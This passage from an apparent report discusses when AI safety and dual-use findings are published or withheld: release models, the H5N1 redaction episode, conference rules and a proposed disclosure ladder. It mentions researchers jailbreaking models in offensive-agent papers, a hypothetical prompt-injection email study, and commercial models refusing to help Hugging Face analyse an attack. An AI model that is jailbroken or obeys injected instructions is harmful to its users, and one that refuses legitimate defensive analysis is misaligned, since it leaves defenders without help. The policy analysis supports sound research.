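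Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute for a withheld model after a random time. The chance that a group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), where a higher *λ* means a faster search. In his main example, *λ* is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After a year, attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. If the capability is equally useful to both, releasing the model would therefore help defenders more. If *λ* were 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would help attackers nearly four times as much as it helped defenders.

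This comparison leaves out opportunists, such as petty fraudsters, who gain almost the full capability from a release because they would never have found a substitute. Commey therefore adds them to the model, along with other drawbacks and benefits, and compares four policies: permanent access through the developer only, a head start for defenders followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions.

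He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and few restrictions in 6.8%. These figures depend on which assumptions he included, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the range of assumptions and in 32.3% when he widened it. More usefully, he found that attackers' ability to switch quickly to a substitute favours release, while widespread opportunistic misuse favours control.

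Commey also calculates when a head start is long enough. If defenders put protection in place at rate *μ* and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

With quick defenders (*μ* = 2.5) and the attackers from the main example, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (*μ* = 0.5) and fast attackers (*λ* = 4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and waiting longer would hardly help.

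Commey cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers might therefore have a substitute for Mythos Preview before the 24-week head start is over.

Restrictions can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, it first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack. They refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Commey says nobody has measured how often restrictions hinder defenders or how quickly attackers find substitutes, so his model is better for working out which facts a laboratory needs than for choosing a policy.

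### What follows for papers

Both of these studies are about releasing models, and their figures do not apply to papers. A laboratory can keep a model on its own servers, monitor its users and cut off anyone who misuses it, but nobody can withdraw an idea once people have read it, even in a private draft. A paper also costs almost nothing to copy and needs no chips to read, although using it may take a lot of skill.

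Giving defenders a head start may work better for papers about patchable flaws than for models. A new model can find thousands of flaws, so nobody knows when defenders will have finished fixing them. A paper usually describes one or a few, so researchers can send it to the developer, wait for the repair, and then publish.

If a flaw can't be patched, waiting may never make publication safe. Researchers then have to consider tiered disclosure, which means releasing different parts of a result to different audiences or at different times. The voice-cloning team could publish a warning for everyone and give its code only to researchers who build detectors. Commey's question about whom withholding delays still applies. If the likely attackers are state agencies with their own AI researchers, keeping the code from everyone else may mainly delay the people building detectors.

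### Safety findings that speed up capabilities

Some safety findings are risky to publish even if no criminal reads them, because developers could use them to build more powerful systems (capability spillover). Giving developers early access therefore does not reduce this risk.

In 2023, researchers on the forum LessWrong debated when to withhold dual-use results, mainly in interpretability. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, a language model design published in December 2022. The computation needed for a text of *n* words grows roughly with *n*² in an ordinary transformer, but with *n* log *n* in H3. Going from 1,000 words to 10,000 therefore takes about 100 times as much computation in a transformer and about 13 times as much in H3. H3's designers drew on an Anthropic study of how transformers pick up patterns in a text. The designers of its successor, Hyena, wrote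 that their work "would not have been possible without" such research.

The post concludes that the two papers probably won't bring powerful AI much closer. One person who replied went further, saying they knew of no capability advance based on interpretability that had lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disagrees. It credits sustained study of transformers' attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements, and counts this in the field's favour. Interpretability research does seem to advance capabilities, but nobody has measured by how much.

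Both sides of the debate cited the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued for publishing because a new paper makes a bigger relative difference to a small field. A commenter on the H3 case argued for caution because most people who could use the paper would use it for capabilities. Someone disagreed, replying that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a single workable way to align a model could be very valuable.

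One commenter argued, more pessimistically, that any understanding deep enough to align a network would also be enough to improve it, just as the same quantum mechanics underlies both reactors and bombs. If so, the interpretability results that are safest to publish are also the least useful for safety. Another commenter hoped to avoid the problem by studying only models' values rather than how transformers work in general, but such narrow research could miss dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

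The most practical suggestion in the debate was to withhold a finding only when there is a specific reason to expect a large gain in capability. A physicist in the 1930s had good reason to be careful with results about nuclear fission, but not with all of physics. A study of how a model represents grammar should normally be public, while one that shows how to halve the cost of training deserves more thought. This seems a sensible default because the benefits of publishing are fairly certain and most papers have little effect on capabilities.

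### The costs of secrecy

If a company says it has a reliable lie detector for AI models but does not release it, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment or look for models whose lies it misses. They have to trust a company that would like people to believe its product is honest. Secrecy also wastes effort. If four laboratories each spend six months inventing the same lie detector, they spend two years of work on one result, and they may all try the same failed methods.

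Safety tools also improve through use. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* quoted the blogger 1a3orn, who argued that interpretability is more like car-making than pure theory because it advances through thousands of small changes by many people. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant that everyone could look inside their own models fairly easily.

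Secrecy can also hide a commercial motive. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscriptions and user data whether or not it makes anyone safer, so the company may restrict a model more than is good for society. It may also release a model too freely if this wins customers while other people suffer from the misuse. Bostrom warns similarly about government secrecy, quoting the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders "access to classified information is the chief source of their power".

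A company that withholds a cheaper training method may honestly believe that publishing it would be dangerous. But if it uses the method to train its own models, it is also protecting its lead over competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led it to withhold the method. An independent reviewer could read the result and judge whether the danger was serious. Commey also wants a laboratory to state in advance what would make it reconsider, such as the release of a foreign equivalent or defenders failing to put the promised protections in place.

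## Which publication rules exist, and are they followed?

Governments, conferences and companies all have rules on publishing dual-use results, but few of these rules can stop a paper from spreading once someone has written it. Biologists learned this first, when an American advisory board tried to keep parts of two influenza papers out of print.

### Two influenza papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use to study how influenza spreads between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The experiments might help health officials prepare for a more infectious strain, but they might also help someone make one.

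American officials sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011, all 23 members recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the papers without the details that would let a malicious reader copy the work. Researchers who needed the details could ask for them. The journals agreed, but *Science* wanted a written plan from the government for sharing the omitted details, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012).

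Three months later, the board changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to do the same with the other. By then most members thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had also proved unworkable, because there was no good international way to get the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

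Of 155 life-science journals that answered a survey, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. The policy that the US government issued in March 2012 therefore focused on the stage when researchers apply for funding, before there are any results to withhold.

### AI researchers try their own rules

OpenAI ended its staged release of GPT-2 in November 2019, when it published the weights of the largest version. It reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also said that its detector could recognise about 95% of the text this version produced, which was not accurate enough to rely on alone. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or there may have been little misuse to prevent. The policy covered only one company's model, and other developers made their own decisions.

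In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required all authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. A year later, the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) cites a study of the NeurIPS statements as showing that a norm does not by itself make authors deal with harm from their work.

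In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, universities and charities, made six recommendations. Researchers should write more about the possible consequences of their work and discuss them openly. Research leaders should consider these consequences early in a project and credit people who identify bad ones. Conferences should make considering consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate process for papers that seem risky. The recommendations were voluntary. The last one has had some success, since NeurIPS and some other conferences now have ethics reviewers who look at papers that the ordinary reviewers flag.

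### Stricter rules at security conferences

Computer security conferences now have some of the most detailed rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six of them and found that all six allow organisers to reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security, which asks for the most, requires authors to say who could benefit from the work and who could suffer, weigh the benefits against the harms, and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe what they did to reduce the harms, or list the harms that remain. Two of the others, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

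Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 to see what researchers had been doing under looser rules. Each paper presented an AI agent that carries out cyberattacks, usually so that organisations can test their own defences. They found 35 of the papers through the Scopus database and the other 19, all preprints, by tracing citations to two early papers, one of them their own. Happe scored every paper on eleven points. Two language models also scored them as a check, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements.

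The papers handled their code and prompts in four ways:

| What the paper did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Released the agent's source code | 21 |
| Printed the attack prompts but did not release the code | 6 |
| Withheld the code or restricted access, and gave security as the reason | 4 |
| Did not mention release | 23 |

Half the papers therefore made code or prompts available and half did not. Researchers gave safety as a reason in only four of the papers that did not. For the other 23, some researchers may also have been concerned about safety, while others may have wanted to sell the agent or never tidied up the code.

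Happe and Cito found that only eight papers (15%) described a concrete countermeasure, which could be reporting a flaw to the company responsible, restricting access to the agent, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. When they also counted general advice, such as hardening one's systems, 11 of the 27 papers that released something included a countermeasure, compared with 7 of the 27 that released nothing. If anything, publishing the agent and helping defenders seem to go together, although the groups are small.

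Nine papers used a jailbreak, a trick to get past a language model's safeguards, and none of them mentioned telling the model's developer. The one paper that found new flaws in ordinary software did report them. Researchers apparently think of a jailbreak as just a step in getting the experiment to run, rather than as a flaw to disclose.

These figures cover only what the papers report, so they would miss a researcher who privately warned a developer. Most of the papers predate the 2026 requirements, so the figures don't show that anyone broke the rules. Many of the papers would have failed those requirements, because only 20 had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy demand, although such a section is easy to add. Happe and Cito suspect that the new rules will lead to better ethics sections but not many more countermeasures, because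 most of the rules only require authors to discuss the harm.

The shortage of countermeasures is less alarming because most of these agents automate attacks that experts already know. Ordinary defences should work against them, and a skilled criminal would learn little. Unskilled criminals could still use the code, and the 23 papers that never mentioned release contain no sign that anyone had considered this risk.

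### What frontier developers publish

Conference rules affect a company only if it wants to publish. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder for its own researchers. Seven current and former scientists at the company told the newspaper about stricter vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. Researchers also said that the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

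Developers publish safety information about their products in separate documents called model cards or system cards. Google and other companies promised at an international summit to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and their assessments of the risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It published a six-page one three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In the meantime, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Both companies eventually published, so the promise had some effect. But safety reports are most useful to people deciding whether to start using a model,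 and anyone who decided in those first weeks had to do so without one.

### Is the reason safety or business?

Companies sometimes cite both competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details. OpenAI did so in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* later gave the report zero out of two for transparency.

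A pattern of decisions is easier to judge than a single one. One clue to why a result was withheld is whether it would help anyone do harm. A paper showing that Google's model does worse than a rival's at some task would hardly help a criminal, so if DeepMind held it back, the reason was almost certainly commercial. The work on OpenAI's weaknesses is a less clear case. If it contained working attacks, there was good reason to wait until OpenAI had fixed the flaws, but Google may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

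The length of a delay is another clue to its purpose. Researchers customarily wait 90 days before publishing a software flaw, which leaves time for a patch. A six-month embargo on a paper that describes no flaw doesn't serve that purpose, but it lets the company use the idea for six months before its competitors can.

The late model cards are harder to defend on safety grounds than the missing details about GPT-4. Attackers can learn very little about how to build or misuse a model from a summary of test results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already publicly available. Google may simply not have finished the documentation, since it called the first release a "preview".

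All of these clues depend on knowing that something has been withheld. The public learned about DeepMind's policy because scientists talked to a newspaper, but no one can rely on that happening.

### The disclosure ladder

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a more dependable method in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026. His code requires safety researchers to share their work publicly, but allows exceptions if they explain them. It sets out four levels of release, which he calls a disclosure ladder. These are meant to let researchers share the evidence for a claim without sharing the capability to do harm. He compares this to drug companies publishing the plan of a trial and the side effects, but not the recipe for the drug.

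Suppose that a university team has a training method that makes email assistants ignore instructions hidden in messages. The team writes 500 attack emails. Before the training, 200 of them fool the assistant (40%), and afterwards only ten of those still do (2%). The team could use the ladder as follows:

| Level | What researchers release | In the email study |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, the test procedure and overall results | The training code, the scores, and the 300 emails that never worked |
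| L1: public with redactions | The same kind of material without the dangerous details | The 190 emails that the training defeated, without the wording that still fools other assistants |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for outsiders whom the researchers have vetted | All 500 emails, for two other laboratories that agree to keep them private and repeat the test |
| L3: delayed release | A notice now, and the material when the risk has fallen | The ten emails that still work, once developers have found a defence |

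Everyone would learn that the method cut successful attacks from 40% to 2%, how the team measured this, and whether two other laboratories got the same result. Nobody outside the three laboratories would get a working attack email. L2 could keep the material from the public permanently, whereas L3 eventually releases it to everyone, so the levels do not quite form a scale from open to secret.

A committee, rather than the team alone, would choose the levels. Its members would be the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. They would have to write down who might misuse the emails, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether something milder than secrecy would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. They would also sign a public log entry describing the kind of material withheld without revealing it. Anyone could challenge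 the decision, and a second committee would then review it, with at least half its members new to the case.

The log would help outsiders judge a company's motives for restricting publication. If a company had recorded 40 restrictions over three years, they could see how many concerned faults in its own products and how many had passed their review date without a release. They still would not see studies the company never wrote up. A company may also replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the subject involves trade secrets, which is when the expert would be most useful. The company would still have to name an external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures.

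The ladder works well for the email study because the evidence for its claims can be separated from the dangerous material. It is harder to apply to a method for halving the cost of training, since anyone who checks the claim learns the method. Even the log carries a risk. Bostrom's reasoning about information hazards implies that announcing the existence of ten working attacks may encourage someone to look for them.

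The ladder is still a proposal, and no conference, funder or laboratory appears to have adopted it. Navaie has tried his scoring system on just eight papers, and he says that nobody has yet validated the code. He expects a company that adopted it alone to lose ground to its competitors, because it would pay for reviews and hostile checks that they could skip. He therefore wants conferences to make the code a condition of acceptance, and funders to spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on teams that try to refute well-known claims. His pilot study of ten alignment papers suggests some need for such teams, because he found none that cited an independent check of its main result.

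### Publishing without peer review

Not everyone in the field wants more review. Jacob Tsimerman, a Canadian mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, announced in September that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute near San Francisco. The institute will bypass peer review "when necessary" and publish ideas as lecture notes or blog posts, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman sees the work as a race against AI's growing capabilities, and says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem of safe superintelligence before the institute opened. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027.

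Navaie worries that people will rely on safety claims that nobody has checked, and Tsimerman worries that the right ideas will come too late. Each may be right about a different kind of work. If a blog post contains a mistaken proof, other mathematicians can find the error, and in the meantime the idea may help them. But if a company wrongly claims that its model is safe to release, customers may act on that claim long before anyone notices the mistake.

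Skipping peer review may also reduce caution less than one would expect, since referees mainly judge whether a paper is correct and interesting. In Happe and Cito's sample, the preprints discussed ethics and misuse about one and a half times as often as the peer-reviewed papers, and all four papers that restricted access for security reasons were preprints. The preprints were also more likely to release code or prompts (68% against 40%). None of these differences was statistically significant, but they do not support the idea that peer review made researchers more careful.

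The institute would lose the delay, during which somebody might notice a dangerous use. Tsimerman wants to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned, and a theorem about this could conceivably also show how to make networks learn faster. Before each post, one colleague from outside the project could look for such uses. This would take a day or two, which should be acceptable even in a race.

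### What would an international norm need?

An international norm on publication would need a rule for when researchers in every country should stop and ask for review, a reviewer they all trust, and a way to pass restricted results across borders. Biology has made the most progress on the first of these. The 2012 US policy covered research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if the research might have any of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily or resist treatment. The current policy, United States Government (2026), no longer depends on a list of pathogens but keeps almost the same seven effects. A researcher can therefore tell fairly quickly whether a project might be covered.

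American officials took a long time to settle the wording. For years they used "gain-of-function" for dangerous experiments, but to a biologist it means any change that gives an organism a new or enhanced trait, including harmless ones. Epstein writes that this ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for a decade. "Capability gain" would cause the same problem in AI, where nearly every useful paper reports one. A trigger for AI would also work better as a list of effects. It might cover results that provide a working way past the safeguards of a widely used model, make cyberattacks much more likely to succeed, or greatly reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

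Once a result meets the trigger, reviewers need a rule for deciding what to do with it. A 2013 American framework for H5N1 research required, among other things, that the altered virus could arise through natural evolution. Studying such a virus might prepare doctors for a real outbreak, whereas studying one that could not evolve naturally would create a danger that hardly anyone would otherwise have faced. A reviewer of AI research could similarly ask whether attackers are likely to find a method soon without help.

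The American policies would be hard to copy for AI because they work mainly through funding. The 2026 policy forbids federal money for the most dangerous experiments, and a researcher who fails to recognise and report one can lose access to such money for up to five years. The policy is much weaker on publication, where it only suggests that editors "could consider" a stricter review. According to Epstein, covering privately funded biology would take new regulations or a new law. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research and can post it on their own websites, so threatening to withdraw grants or reject papers would hardly affect them. The policy also mostly exempts purely computational research, so it does not prohibit using an AI model to design a dangerous virus, as long as nobody makes the virus and no country or institution on the government's list of concern takes part.

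Even one government can struggle to keep such rules in place. The 2024 American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

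Reviewers need information that researchers do not have. Holtcamp describes a study that made mousepox deadlier, using a technique that might also work on smallpox. Neither the researchers nor the journal's editors could properly judge the danger, because they had no access to classified information about who might have smallpox. Members of the American advisory board had security clearance so that they could see such information. But clearance from one government does not make other governments trust the reviewers. In February 2012, while the board still wanted to redact the H5N1 papers, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication.

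The amount of review work may be manageable. When researchers screened 3,444 progress reports on American medical research for dual-use potential, they flagged 2.9%. If the same share of the 999 frontier safety papers at the 2026 machine learning conferences needed a closer look, reviewers would have about 29 to read. The share may well be higher in AI safety, because the field studies attacks. Speed would be a bigger problem, because the new American review body has up to 90 days for each case, and open-weight models can match closed ones at cyber tasks within four to seven months.

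The plan for the H5N1 papers failed because there was no workable way to share restricted results across borders, and nobody has found one since. Export controls are the main rules that states already have for technology crossing borders, but they mostly exempt basic research and anything already public. They can stop a company from sending a secret design to a foreign customer, but not from putting the same design on the internet. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule of this kind for AI, which controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. It withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

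When states do apply export controls to research, they can easily hinder the people they want to protect. Fouchier got an export licence under protest because the Dutch government required one before he could send his H5N1 paper to *Science*. In 2013 the about 40 states that coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement added certain tools connected with hacking software to their control list. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a security flaw, and in 2017 the states exempted such warnings.

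No international norm with all three parts exists for AI. The Paris declaration comes closest among governments, but it leaves each signatory to decide which findings are too sensitive to publish. A full system for sharing restricted results would be of little use without China, but the current American policy on biology forbids funding research in "countries of concern".

In software security, researchers customarily warn a company before publishing a flaw. This custom already works across borders without a treaty or a review board, and extending it to jailbreaks could be a more modest place to start. A researcher who found a method that works on a model people are using would send it to the developer, who needs no security clearance to understand it. Rival countries could probably accept this, since it serves their mutual interest and reveals no state secrets. As with software, there would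 have to be a deadline, so that a developer could not bury the finding by doing nothing. The custom would not help much with open-weight models, because their developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.
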